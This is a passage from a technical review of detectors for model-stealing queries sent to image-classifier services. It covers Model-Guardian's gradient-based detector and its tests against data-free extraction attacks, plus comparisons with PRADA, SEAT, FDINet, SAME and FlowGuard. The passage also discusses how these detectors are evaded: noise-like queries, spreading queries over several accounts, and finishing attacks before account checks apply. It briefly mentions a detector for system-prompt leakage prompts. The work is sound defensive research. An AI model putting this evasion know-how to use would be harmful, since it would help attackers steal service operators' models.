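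Tan and colleagues concede that some texture survives. They also plotted which regions of the map influenced their classifier most, and found that these were mainly the face for real portraits and the background for most fakes. They conclude that gradients carry high-level features, not low-level ones such as texture, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the content is gone. Their test on other subjects supports the claim better. A detector trained only on horses, with a ProGAN discriminator as the transformation model, averaged 98.2% on ProGAN pictures from twenty categories, from airplanes to sofas, so it can't have relied much on the shape of a horse. But the map may still have contained content that the detector ignored.

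Converting a picture to a gradient also cannot add evidence about where the picture came from. With $M$ fixed, $g$ is calculated from $x$ alone, so any information in $g$ was already in the pixels. The conversion can only help by using what $M$ learned earlier to make useful differences easier to learn from a limited training set, so $M$ must have learned something relevant. An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this. They trained detectors on ProGAN faces and tested them on StyleGAN2 faces. The detector trained on pixels scored 64.2%. Using gradients from a ProGAN discriminator with random weights lowered the score to 52.4%, while using gradients from one trained on bedrooms raised it to 96.5%.

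However, the improvement is smaller than that gain in accuracy suggests. The bedroom discriminator raised average precision on the StyleGAN2 faces from 96.2% to 99.6%. The pixel detector already ranked most fakes above the real pictures, and its errors came mainly from a badly placed cut-off.

Other methods serve the same purpose without gradients. *Data-Independent Operator* (2024) describes a detector that suppresses content with handcrafted filters and a single pre-trained layer. Tan's group later moved on to the NPR detector, which it introduced in *Rethinking the Up Sampling Operations in CNN based Generative Network* (2024). The gradient $g$ holds useful information beyond the high-frequency part of each image. When Tan and colleagues replaced the gradients with that part alone, average accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.1%.

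### Faint traces, compression and re-tests

The last two rows of the toy table suggest why gradients might help to find artifacts. The two pixels differ by only 0.01, as they might in a faint stripe across a flat patch of sky. Swapping their values switches $u_1$ off and changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (0, 2), which is as much as it changes between the pixel values (3, 1) and (0.2, 1). So in flat areas, the map can make a barely measurable trace obvious.

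The same sensitivity would make the map fragile, since compression and noise also change pixels by small amounts. Tan and colleagues tested this by altering each test picture with a probability of one half. JPEG compression lowered average accuracy from 86.3% to 69.5%, and added noise lowered it to 69.1%. If the untouched pictures still scored 86.3%, the compressed ones must have scored about $2 \times 69.5 - 86.3 = 52.7\%$ and the noisy ones 51.9%, which is hardly better than guessing. LGrad's training used only random cropping, whereas Yang and colleagues also blurred and compressed training pictures, which may have made their detector more robust.

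Two other groups have re-tested LGrad. In *AI-Generated Image Detection*, Tasnim, Uddin and Malik (2025) obtained 82.9% on the eight generators that Tan's group had used, fairly close to the original result. LGrad also scored about 83% on two collections of diffusion pictures, but 62.3% on a third and 56.7% on nine other GANs. It recognised 41.5% of the fakes from recent systems such as Flux and Midjourney, the second-best result of the ten detectors tested. The best, NPR, reached 91.1% because it tended to call pictures fake in general.

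For a service with paying customers, wrongly flagging real photographs matters as much as missing fakes. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, retrained LGrad on fakes from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion. On ProGAN's test set, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real pictures. On eight other test sets, with fakes from newer GANs and face-swapping tools, it wrongly flagged between 12% and 19% of the real pictures and caught between 0.5% and 77.0% of the fakes. The real pictures in these eight sets came from different collections than the training pictures, much as customers' uploads would. The tests did not include stealing queries, which usually look far less natural than forensic fakes, but the results show that the gradient representation alone does not guarantee that a detector will transfer to new image sources.

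### From fake photographs to stealing queries

Yang and colleagues kept the StyleGAN discriminator trained on bedrooms, the scaling to 0–255 and the ResNet-50 classifier. They had compared five kinds of input on stealing queries, and the discriminator's gradients won, with an average detection rate of 94.9% against 72.5% for plain pixels. Their main change was to train three classifiers instead of one, each on 20,000 fake and 20,000 real pictures:

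| Fake pictures | Real pictures |
|---|---|
| Queries from the stealing attack DFME | TinyImageNet, small photographs of everyday things |
| ProGAN | LSUN, scenes and objects |
| ADM, a diffusion model | ImageNet |

A defender can generate DFME queries without catching an attacker. Yang and colleagues ran DFME against their own classifier, kept the resulting generator and fed it random numbers to produce the queries. They included the other two training sets because an attacker might send realistic pictures from a general-purpose generator. The ProGAN set follows Wang's forensic study, which, as Mahara and Rishe describe it, also used LSUN photographs and a ResNet-50.

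A separate classifier for diffusion pictures makes sense if they carry different traces. In *Mixture of Low-rank Experts for Transferable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) plotted average spectra for eleven kinds of fake pictures. ADM's pictures differed from real ones mainly at low frequencies, while LDM and DALL-E left similar grid patterns. A single ADM classifier may therefore not cover every modern generator.

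Yang and colleagues matched the real pictures to the fakes by subject, which reduces the risk that a classifier learns the subject instead of the trace. This works for ProGAN and ADM because both produce recognisable scenes and objects. No collection of photographs can match DFME's queries, so the DFME classifier could have learned appearance instead of traces. Converting the pictures to gradients would not necessarily prevent this.

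Picture size is another possible shortcut. StyleGAN's bedroom discriminator takes pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, so TinyImageNet photographs (64 × 64) would need a fourfold enlargement in each direction, and queries aimed at a CIFAR-10 classifier (32 × 32) would need an eightfold one. Enlargement is itself up-sampling, so the detector's classifier might learn to separate photographs from queries by their enlargement factor. It would then also flag legitimate CIFAR-10 photographs, which need the same eightfold enlargement. Yang and colleagues report few false positives in their CIFAR-10 comparison, which suggests that the classifier did not rely on this shortcut.

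### From one picture to a closed account

The service converts each query to a gradient once and passes the result to all three classifiers. If any of them classifies the picture as fake, the service treats the query as malicious.

This rule lets each classifier specialise, but their false positives add up. If each classifier wrongly flags a share $a$ of honest pictures, and the three make their mistakes independently, the combined false positive rate is

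$$1-(1-a)^3.$$

With $a = 1.4\%$, this gives a combined rate of $1-0.986^3 \approx 4.1\%$. Yang and colleagues report an average of 4.12% for the whole detector, which is consistent with individual rates near 1.4%, although they do not list the classifiers separately. The three classifiers could share many of their mistakes, however, because they all use the same gradient. If they erred on exactly the same pictures, the combined rate would equal the individual rate.

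The rate of false flags rises as the defender adds classifiers for new generators. Under the same assumptions, ten classifiers would wrongly flag about 13% of honest users' pictures. A majority vote among three would cut the rate to about 0.06%, but it would miss a diffusion picture that only the ADM classifier flagged. The defender could instead set a stricter cut-off for each classifier, but would then miss more attack queries.

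The service also counts each user's total queries and flagged queries. It answers unflagged queries normally and returns altered probabilities for flagged ones. Once a user has sent 50,000 queries, the service cuts them off if more than 50% were flagged. Yang and colleagues chose both numbers by judgement. Lowering the query count would stop attackers sooner but judge honest customers on less evidence, while lowering the percentage would catch more evasive attackers but risk cutting off more honest customers. The 50,000 queries are 0.25% of the 20 million that the attackers had for CIFAR-10, or about 24 rounds of MAZE. QEDG, which needs only 30,000 queries, would finish before the rule applied, though the service could still have altered many of the answers it received.

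The detector keeps separate totals for each account, so it can't stop an attacker who spreads the queries over several accounts, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that using several accounts raises the attacker's costs and that the altered answers would still do some damage to the clone.

Converting one 256 × 256 pixel picture takes 0.077 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Yang and colleagues call this overhead minimal. Processing one picture at a time, the detector would convert about 13 per second, or 50,000 queries in just over an hour. The 0.077 seconds excludes the time taken by the three ResNet-50 classifiers. Each query needs a forward and a backward pass through the discriminator and a forward pass through each classifier. The ResNet-34 that the detector protects is smaller and needs only one forward pass to answer. A service that sells few queries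 at a high price might not notice the difference, but one that sells millions of cheap answers could spend more on screening queries than on answering them.

### Other gradients in model stealing

The word "gradient" has other meanings in this literature. MAZE and DFME estimate a gradient to train the generator. Some output perturbation defences concern a different gradient, which the attacker uses to train the clone. MAD alters the returned probabilities to disturb that gradient, and InI trains the victim in a way meant to isolate it.

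| Gradient | What changes | In response to | Who calculates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient representation | Summed output of a fixed network | The query's pixels | The defender, by backpropagation |
| Estimate in MAZE and DFME | Disagreement between victim and clone | The query's pixels | The attacker, from repeated queries |
| Training gradient that MAD and InI target | The clone's error on the victim's answers | The clone's parameters | The attacker, by backpropagation |

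The defender calculates the gradient representation without using the victim or the clone. The defender can do this before the victim answers, and the result is the same whether the service returns soft or hard labels. The representation also does not depend on how the attacker gets a gradient for training the generator, so the defender can use the detector against Dual Student, which relies on the clones' own gradients, as well as against MAZE and DFME.

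## Training on one attack and testing on six others

A detector generalises if it works on something that its training set did not contain. In their review of forensic detectors, Mahara and Rishe distinguish generalising to a new family of generators (such as diffusion models after training on GANs), to a new subject (such as animals after training on faces) and to a new collection of pictures. For a service that sells a classifier, the attackers and customers can also change.

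| What is new | What Yang and colleagues tested |
|---|---|
| The stealing attack | Six attacks that were not in the training set |
| The image generator | Six GANs and five diffusion models that were not in the training set |
| The victim model or its data | Clone accuracy on three datasets |
| The honest customers | Real pictures, without a breakdown by kind |
| An attacker who knows about the detector | Nothing |

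By Mahara and Rishe's standard, the generator tests do not involve a new family, because the training set already contained a GAN and a diffusion model. The attack tests matter most to a defender, who has to expect attacks that nobody has published yet.

### Single queries from seven attacks

For each of the seven attacks, Yang and colleagues had the detector classify 10,000 queries and 10,000 real pictures, each one separately. They tested five kinds of input: the pixels themselves and gradient representations from four transformation models. The table gives the detection rates in per cent and the averages over the six unseen attacks, calculated from those rates.

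| Attack | Pixels | ResNet-18 gradients | CLIP gradients | ProGAN discriminator gradients | StyleGAN discriminator gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME (in training) | 97.43 | 96.38 | 98.07 | 98.12 | 98.36 |
| MAZE | 79.18 | 85.22 | 93.72 | 95.46 | 97.16 |
| DisGUIDE | 76.34 | 83.12 | 91.59 | 94.03 | 96.37 |
| Dual Student | 71.95 | 80.02 | 87.43 | 92.75 | 95.58 |
| DFMS | 61.09 | 69.28 | 76.04 | 85.77 | 93.75 |
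| QUDA | 56.92 | 65.13 | 74.95 | 78.62 | 91.74 |
| DaST | 64.82 | 73.06 | 81.12 | 83.35 | 91.47 |
| Average of the six unseen attacks | 68.38 | 75.97 | 84.14 | 88.33 | 94.35 |
| Average false positive rate, all seven tests | 7.98 | 5.81 | 4.89 | 4.85 | 4.12 |

On DFME, the training attack, all five inputs score within two points of each other, so testing on it alone would have shown little benefit from using gradients. On the other six attacks, the StyleGAN discriminator's gradients score 26 points higher than pixels. A looser cut-off can't explain this gain, because the false positive rate also fell by almost half.

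Most of the improvement depends on which network supplies the gradients. Gradients from ResNet-18, an ordinary object classifier, add less than 8 points to the pixel result, and switching to the StyleGAN discriminator adds another 18. If gradients helped by filtering out a picture's content, those from all four networks should help. The figures therefore better support Yang and colleagues' other explanation, that a discriminator is naturally good at spotting artifacts. The four kinds of network also rank in the same order as in Tan's forensic tests of recognising realistic fakes.

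As published, Dual Student uses the same three-layer generator as DFME but trains it differently. The pixel detector's detection rate fell from 97.43% on DFME to 71.95% on Dual Student. A detector that had learned a trace left by those layers should have caught both attacks about equally well, so this one seems to have learned something peculiar to the DFME generator it was trained on. With the StyleGAN discriminator's gradients, the rate fell by less than 3 points.

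The pixel detector did worst on QUDA and DFMS. Both attacks start from a GAN trained on pictures, so their queries probably look more natural, which would make them harder to catch for a detector that responds to appearance. Detection of these two attacks also improved most with the StyleGAN discriminator's gradients, by 35 points for QUDA and 33 for DFMS. But they remained harder to detect than MAZE, DisGUIDE and Dual Student, so appearance may still play some part. DaST does not fit this pattern, because its generator does not start from such a GAN and it still had the lowest detection rate of all with the final detector.

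With the StyleGAN discriminator, the false positive rate was 2.32% in the DFME test, 3.09% for DFMS, 3.52% for QUDA, 3.65% for Dual Student, 5.01% for DisGUIDE, 5.23% for MAZE and 6.05% for DaST. The real pictures don't depend on the attack, so a fixed detector should wrongly flag about the same share of them in each test. With 10,000 pictures, chance would move a 4% rate by only about 0.4 points either way, so either the real pictures or the detector differed between tests. The DFME test had the lowest false positive rate with all five inputs, perhaps because its real pictures were closest to the photographs in the training set. If so, the 4.12% average depends on the mix of pictures, and a service whose customers upload other kinds could see a higher rate.

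### More training pictures

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of training pictures, half of them real and half generated, and repeated the test with the StyleGAN discriminator.

| Training pictures | DFME detected | Six unseen attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90.92% | 89.09% | 8.48% |
| 10,000 | 94.66% | 91.48% | 7.09% |
| 20,000 | 95.97% | 93.04% | 5.57% |
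| 40,000 | 98.36% | 94.35% | 4.12% |
| 60,000 | 98.19% | 94.27% | 4.40% |

A detector using gradients scored 89% on the unseen attacks after training on 5,000 pictures, compared with 68% for one using pixels and trained on 40,000. Their false positive rates were nearly the same. This strongly supports the gradient representation, at least on these attacks.

Yang and colleagues chose 40,000 training pictures and write that the detector overfits beyond that, meaning it starts to learn details that hold only for those pictures. The evidence for overfitting is thin, because the average detection rate over all seven attacks fell by only 0.09 points between 40,000 and 60,000 pictures, and chance would often produce a drop that large. It seems safer to say that the detection rate had levelled off.

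Larger training sets helped most with the attack they contained. Going from 5,000 to 40,000 pictures raised the detection rate by 7.4 points on DFME and 5.3 points on the others, widening the gap from 1.8 to 4.0 points. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) argues that forensic detectors generalise badly because their training sets cover too few kinds of generated picture, and that adding more pictures does not solve this by itself. This may be why the detection rate on DaST stayed below 92% even with 60,000 pictures. Adding queries from a second or third attack might have raised the rate where adding more pictures from the same sources did not, but the experiment kept the three sources of fakes fixed.

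### Pictures from ordinary generators

Yang and colleagues also tested the detector on seven GANs and six diffusion models to cover attackers who use general-purpose generators. This time, they counted batches of 50 pictures.

| Generator | Batches detected | Connection with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100% | In the training set |
| StarGAN | 100% | |
| BigGAN | 99% | |
| CycleGAN | 99% | |
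| GauGAN | 98% | |
| StyleGAN | 97% | Its discriminator is the transformation model |
| StyleGAN2 | 96% | Successor of StyleGAN |
| ADM | 100% | In the training set |
| LDM | 98% | |
| Glide | 98% | |
| Guided | 97% | From the same paper as ADM |
| DALL-E | 95% | |
| Stable Diffusion, version 1 | 94% | From the same paper as LDM |

The averages are 98.43% for the GANs and 97.00% for the diffusion models, with about 1% of honest batches wrongly flagged. Overlap with the training set hardly affects the averages. The GAN average is 98.17% without ProGAN, and the diffusion average is 96.25% without ADM and Guided.

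Counting batches has a much larger effect. Suppose the detector calls a batch malicious when it flags more than half of the 50 pictures, and its mistakes are independent. A detector that caught only 65% of single pictures would then catch about 98% of batches, so these results are compatible with a detector that misses a third of the pictures. The batch rule may be different, though. If the detector flags 4% of honest pictures independently, an honest batch would practically never reach 26 flags, but the detector wrongly flagged about one honest batch in a hundred. Either fewer flags are enough to call a batch malicious, or the false flags cluster. The per-query figures for stealing attacks do not have this problem.

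LGrad, the method behind the detector, can find single pictures much harder to classify. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) trained it on ADM alone, much as Yang and colleagues trained one of their three classifiers, and tested it on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. Its accuracy was 99.9% on ADM and 94.2% on Glide but 56.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. If it classified nearly all the real pictures correctly, as it did in the ADM test, it caught only about 13% of the Stable Diffusion ones. Its average accuracy over eight generators was 71.6%, slightly below the 74.8% of Wang's pixel method with the same training pictures. In average precision, which does not depend on the cut-off, LGrad was slightly ahead, at 94.0% against 92.4%. So the advantage of gradients over pixels in the stealing tests does not hold for every choice of training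 and test pictures.

*GenShield* (2026) also reports an average of 75.34% for LGrad over sixteen generators, with results between 55.70% and 99.83%. Neither test used Model-Guardian's three classifiers or its blurred and compressed training pictures, so we can't infer Model-Guardian's exact score from them. But the results make a rate of 94% for single Stable Diffusion pictures seem unlikely.

All thirteen generators in Yang's test predate 2023. Li and colleagues included newer ones when they re-tested LGrad. It caught 76.6% of the pictures from FLUX.1, 62.7% from Stable Diffusion XL, 42.4% from Stable Diffusion 3, 40.2% from Imagen 3 and 29.7% from DALL-E 3. It also wrongly flagged about 16% of the real pictures in the same tests. An attacker in 2026 has no reason to use an older generator if a newer one is harder to detect.

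### Choosing the design on the test attacks

Yang and colleagues appear to have chosen the transformation model and the number of training pictures based on results from the same seven attacks they used to evaluate the finished system. This usually makes a result look too good, because the chosen design may have scored better partly by suiting those particular attacks. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) uses a cleaner procedure, setting the cut-off and the length of training on a separate validation set before testing on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which were not used to make either choice.

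The damage is probably small for these two choices. The StyleGAN discriminator had the highest detection rate on every one of the seven attacks, so a developer who chose by any six of them would have picked the same network. Tan's forensic results also pointed to it. Choosing 60,000 training pictures instead of 40,000 would have changed the average on unseen attacks by less than a tenth of a point. Other settings, such as the cut-off, the length of training and the way of altering the training pictures, might have mattered more, but there are no figures for alternatives.

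### What the classifiers learned from

Only one of the three classifiers was trained on DFME's queries, and no result shows which classifier caught which attack. The detector flags 91.74% of QUDA's queries. The DFME classifier may have caught nearly all of them, or the ProGAN classifier may have caught most of them, since QUDA also relies on a GAN. If it was the DFME classifier, training on one stealing attack helps a detector recognise a rather different one. If it was the ProGAN classifier, the detector has recognised one GAN after training on another, which forensic researchers have known to be possible since 2019. Running the same test with each classifier alone would show which explanation is right, with very little extra work.

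The DFME result is uncertain in a similar way. If the DFME test queries came from the same generator as the training queries, the 98.36% measures how well the detector recognises the output of that one network. A second DFME attack, with different random starting values or a different victim, would produce a different generator, and the detection rate on its queries could be lower.

After an account has sent 50,000 queries, the service decides whether to close it. The attacker's generator has barely begun to learn by then. DFME sends 1,792 queries for each generator update, so it has made only about 28 of the roughly 11,000 updates in a full attack. Thesia and Suthar describe the early output of such generators as noise that a defender should easily notice. They are probably right, but a detector trained on the output of a finished generator has no examples of these early queries in its training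 data. Testing the detector at several stages of an attack would show whether it can recognize them.

### Leaving out whole families

Yang and colleagues trained a detector on queries from only DFME, which they describe as a randomly selected attack, and tested it on all seven attacks. Repeating this with each of the other six as the training attack would show whether detectors trained on DFME transfer unusually well. A detector trained on DaST's queries, for instance, might transfer much worse.

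In a leave-one-family-out test, the researcher instead groups the attacks into families, trains on all but one family and tests on the one left out. This imitates a defender who knows all the published attacks and then meets a new type. Leaving out a single attack would make the test too easy if similar attacks stayed in the training set, as DFME would if only Dual Student were removed.

Similar tests in network security show that detectors can miss attacks they were not trained on. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) left each of six families of network attack out of training in turn and allowed the detectors a false positive rate of 1%. The best detector, a random forest, caught 76.2% of the unseen attack traffic on average, and a transformer caught 22.8%. The only family that every model detected was a flooding attack with a close relative still in the training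 set. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the detectors caught none of the 159 traffic records from two unseen families, although their overall score stayed above 0.97 because nearly all the traffic was harmless.

The first of these studies also found that results could vary widely by chance from one training run to the next. The transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic in one of five training runs and none in the other four. Yang and colleagues report averages of five runs without their spread, but their averages are too high for the runs to have varied that much. Even if four runs caught every DaST query, the fifth must have caught at least 57% of them to give an average of 91.47%.

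Some detectors easily catch kinds of attack they were not trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The detector was trained four times, each time leaving out one of four attack families. On average, it caught 99.98% of the prompts from the missing family, with no false positives. The score may be this high because the families have a lot in common, or because the harmless prompts in the test were unusually easy to tell from the attacks.

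For Model-Guardian, one family could contain the attacks that train a generator from scratch (DFME, MAZE, Dual Student and DisGUIDE). DFMS and QUDA, which rely on a GAN trained on pictures, could form a second, and DaST, with its branched generator, a third. A test that leaves out DFMS and QUDA must also leave out the ProGAN classifier, because otherwise the detector would still have learned from a GAN. If the detector still caught nine tenths of QUDA's queries, the case for a trace shared across attacks would be much stronger than it is now. *Hierarchical Channel Stacking* (2026) tested a forensic detector only on new pictures from generators it had trained on, and states that its results do not establish this kind of generalisation. Model-Guardian's scores on ProGAN and ADM do not establish it either.

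### Replications and follow-ups

All the figures for Model-Guardian come from the group that built it, and there seems to be no published replication as of October 2026. The conference paper by Yang and colleagues is six pages long, and the per-query test appears in an appendix to the longer version, so the conference's reviewers may not have checked it. Later work on data-free stealing has mostly pursued other approaches. *FlowGuard*, for example, aims to improve on PRADA and FDINet, two older detectors that judge groups of queries.

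The DiMEx attack would be a good subject for a follow-up because it searches for useful queries among the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 can make. Thesia and Suthar report that after only 2,000 queries their clone agreed with the victim on 52.1% of house numbers. They argue that DiMEx gets past detectors that compare the distribution of queries with that of normal traffic, since each picture looks natural. A detector that examines single pictures for generator traces might still catch them. The closest evidence is that Model-Guardian flagged 94% of Stable Diffusion batches. But DiMEx has to shrink its pictures to the size the victim accepts, 32 × 32 pixels for CIFAR-10, which could remove much of the trace. Like QEDG, it could also finish before the service has counted 50,000 queries.

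## Detectors that use other signals, and what re-tests show

Model-Guardian looks for a generator's traces in each picture, but several other detectors ignore such traces. PRADA and SEAT compare the queries from one account with each other, while FDINet, SAME and FlowGuard measure how far a query lies from the victim's training data. If they catch data-free attacks equally well, a defender may not need to look for traces. The published results are hard to compare because different teams report very different detection rates for the same detector on the same attack.

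### Comparing an account's queries with each other

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) based *PRADA* on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. They expected the distances between an honest customer's pictures to be distributed similarly. An attacker controls how far each new query lies from the earlier ones, so the attacker's distances should bunch at particular values.

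For each new query, PRADA takes the class that the victim assigns to it and finds the nearest stored query of that class from the same account. It adds the distance between them to a list. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic on the remaining $n$:

$$W=\frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

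Here $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar d$ is the average distance, and the constants $a_i$ come from the values expected in a sorted normal sample. $W$ is close to 1 for normally distributed distances and lower for other distributions. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold, which Juuti and colleagues set between 0.87 and 0.96.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs, using four attacks, none of which had a trained generator. Three of the attacks started with real pictures and then sent altered copies. On the digit classifier, PRADA detected these within 20 to 40 queries of the switch to altered copies. The fourth attack sent 5,000 pictures of random noise before it began to probe the boundaries between classes, and PRADA detected it only after the probing began. Juuti and colleagues also used noise pictures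 as one kind of honest traffic in their false-positive tests.

An attacker whose queries resemble noise might therefore get past PRADA, and *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) found that this happened. Its attack starts each picture as random noise and adjusts it until the clone gives a chosen answer. PRADA detected none of 300,000 such queries to a digit classifier. Yuan and colleagues think the distances between the pictures were too small. Another possible reason is that the squared distance between two noise pictures adds up hundreds of independent pixel differences, so its distribution is close to normal. PRADA also needed about 33 hours to process the 300,000 pictures.

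SEAT looks for pairs of near-identical queries. It uses an encoder $E$, a network that gives similar-looking pictures similar codes, and counts the pairs in a batch whose codes lie closer together than some radius $r$:

$$\#\{(i,j):\ i<j,\ \|E(x_i)-E(x_j)\|<r\}.$$

In tests on seven data-free attacks, Yang and colleagues found that SEAT caught 9% to 14% of attack batches of 50 queries and 54% to 81% of batches of 500. SEAT has about a hundred times as many chances to find a match in the larger batch, which contains 124,750 pairs of queries compared with 1,225 in the smaller one.

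SEAT should detect MAZE easily, because most queries in a real MAZE attack come in groups of near-copies. DisGUIDE sends no such groups. Yet in batches of 500, SEAT caught only 65% of MAZE's batches and 81% of DisGUIDE's. This is probably because Yang and colleagues tested new images from MAZE's generator and left out the near-copies that the attacker sends to estimate gradients. If so, their test understates how well SEAT would do against the full traffic of MAZE or DFME.

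Extraction Monitor, another older detector, trains a clone on each account's queries and raises an alarm when the clone's predictions come to agree with the victim's. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *FDINET* that these clones learned a lot from honest customers' photographs and very little from the queries of DFME and DaST, so the alarm would mostly flag honest customers.

### Measuring the distance from the training data

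FDINet, the detector that Yao and colleagues propose, uses the victim's own layers to measure how unusual a query is. For each class $c$, the defender chooses $K$ training pictures $a_{c,1},\dots,a_{c,K}$ that the victim classifies with high confidence. These pictures are the anchors. When a query $x$ arrives, the victim assigns it to a class, and FDINet computes its distance from each anchor of that class in each of $L$ layers:

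$$I_j^{\,l}(x)=\big\|V^l(x)-V^l(a_{c,j})\big\|_2 ,$$

where $V^l$ is the output of the victim's layer $l$. With the 100 anchors and five layers that Yao and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, every query yields a list of 500 distances. A small network then classifies the list as benign or malicious.

The network is trained with the victim's training pictures as benign examples and real photographs from another collection as malicious ones. For CIFAR-10, that collection was CINIC-10, which also shows everyday objects. FDINet's training therefore includes no generated pictures. FDINet judges accounts by batches of queries, and flags a batch if the share it classifies as malicious is more than three standard deviations above the average for honest batches.

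Yao and colleagues tested FDINet on classifiers of everyday objects, traffic signs, faces and skin lesions. With batches of 50 queries, it detected between 99.8% and 100% of DFME's batches and between 97.4% and 100% of DaST's, and wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of batches from honest users. It did worse against attackers who sent real photographs. On CIFAR-10, it detected 80% and 82% of the batches from two attacks that drew their queries from CINIC-10. The researchers attribute these lower rates to the overlap between the two datasets.

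Detecting DaST on CIFAR-10 is a minor achievement, because the attack barely worked. Yao and colleagues report a top-3 accuracy of 35.18% for its clone, where randomly guessing three of the ten classes would score 30%. Yang and colleagues report the same 35.18% as the ordinary accuracy of their undefended DaST clone. One of the two papers may have mislabelled the figure, and the match is a further sign that part of the undefended row in Model-Guardian's results comes from earlier work.

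Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *SAME*, object to training on stand-in outliers, as FDINet does, because such a detector should fail when the real attack queries look different from the stand-ins. FDINet's results on DFME count against this, at least for queries as strange as DFME's. SAME itself needs only the victim's training pictures. A masked autoencoder, a network that learns to restore pictures with parts hidden, rebuilds each query $x$ as $\hat x$. The detector then computes

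$$S(x)=\alpha\,\|x-\hat x\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|V(x)-A(\hat x)\|^2 ,$$

where $A$ is an auxiliary copy of the victim, trained on rebuilt pictures, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. An unfamiliar picture should be hard to rebuild, which raises the first term. Real pictures with small adversarial changes rebuild almost as well as honest ones, so Xie and colleagues added the second term to catch them. The service can refuse queries with a high score, or make the user's computer solve a puzzle that gets harder as the score rises. Xie and colleagues tested SAME on DFME and two attacks that start from real pictures, and report that it outperformed earlier detectors. The re-tests of PRADA and FDINet discussed below do not include SAME.

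FlowGuard estimates how probable a query is among legitimate data. It trains a continuous normalizing flow, a model that moves random numbers step by step along a learned velocity field $v_\theta$ until they form realistic pictures. To judge a query $x$, the detector runs the movement backwards to the random numbers $z_0$ and computes

$$\log p(x)=\log p_0(z_0)-\int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial z}(z_t,t)\right)dt .$$

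The first term is the log-probability density of $z_0$ under a normal distribution. The integral corrects for how the flow spreads points apart, which lowers their density. If the flow doubled a single number, so that $x=2z_0$, the density would halve, and $\log p(x)=\log p_0(x/2)-\log 2$. That gives $-2.11$ for $x=2$ and $-9.61$ for $x=8$, so a cut-off of $-5$ would pass $x=2$ and flag $x=8$.

FlowGuard is meant for energy networks, but *FlowGuard* tests it on CIFAR-10 images. It flagged 96.5% of MAZE's queries and 100% of DisGUIDE's, but also blocked 17% of legitimate queries. The legitimate images came from the same dataset as the flow's training data, so they should have been among the easiest to accept. The test used only 200 legitimate queries, so the true rate of wrongly blocked queries could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 23%.

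A known weakness of likelihood is that flows and similar models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. FlowGuard flags only unusually low likelihoods, so it would miss a generator whose pictures have unusually high ones.

### Batches and single queries

FDINet's published rates count batches, and FlowGuard's count single queries. A batch rate can be far higher or far lower than the single-query rate behind it. Suppose a detector flags each query with probability $p$, independently of the others, and condemns a batch of $n$ when it has flagged more than half. The chance of condemning the batch is

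$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

| Single queries flagged | Batches of 50 condemned | Batches of 500 condemned |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | practically none | practically none |
| 45% | 20% | 1% |
| 55% | 72% | 99% |
| 70% | 99.8% | practically all |

Small differences between honest and malicious queries therefore add up across a batch. The detector in the middle rows misclassifies nearly half of all single queries, but it separates honest from malicious batches of 500 almost perfectly.

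Model-Guardian's false-positive rates do not fit a majority rule, as the first row shows. Yang and colleagues report up to 0.6% for honest batches of 50 and up to 2% for honest batches of 500, so they may have used a lower cut-off. Under FDINet's rule of three standard deviations above the honest average, seven flags would be enough to classify a batch of 50 as an attack. This would happen by chance in about 0.4% of honest batches, which agrees well with the rates reported for that size. For honest batches of 500, the same rule would misclassify about 0.2%, well below 2%, though the 2% probably represents only two batches out of a hundred.

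Model-Guardian flags 91.47% of DaST's single queries but missed 2.7% of its batches of 50. If the missed queries were spread evenly, even a majority rule should catch practically every batch, and a lower cut-off would catch still more. The missed queries must therefore have clustered, either in certain stretches of the attack or in one of the five runs that Yang and colleagues averaged.

FDINet's cut-offs suggest that its false flags cluster too. If it flagged each honest query independently with a 30% chance, its cut-off would be 49% for batches of 50 and 36% for batches of 500, because larger batches vary less. Yao and colleagues obtained cut-offs of 47% and 48% for CIFAR-10, and the cut-off hardly changed with batch size on their other three datasets either. Honest batches therefore seem to differ in how often their queries are flagged, perhaps because some contain more unusual pictures.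 A service's false flags would then fall heavily on a few customers, and collecting more queries before judging those customers would not clear them.

### The same detectors in different hands

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for the attacks that more than one group used. It omits PRADA for batches of 50 because PRADA waits for more than 100 distances before flagging anything, and so flagged nothing in those batches.

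| Detector | Tested by | Unit | DaST | DFME | MAZE | DisGUIDE | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Yao and colleagues | 500 | 19 | 30 | – | – | 36 (0 for DaST) |
| PRADA | Yang and colleagues | 500 | 18 | 32 | 22 | 25 | 34 |
| PRADA | *FlowGuard* | 1 | – | – | 84.0 | 83.3 | 0 |
| SEAT | Yao and colleagues | 50 | 13.9 | 12.2 | – | – | 0–0.1 |
| SEAT | Yang and colleagues | 50 | 13.6 | 11.8 | 10.2 | 13.8 | 0.8–0.9 |
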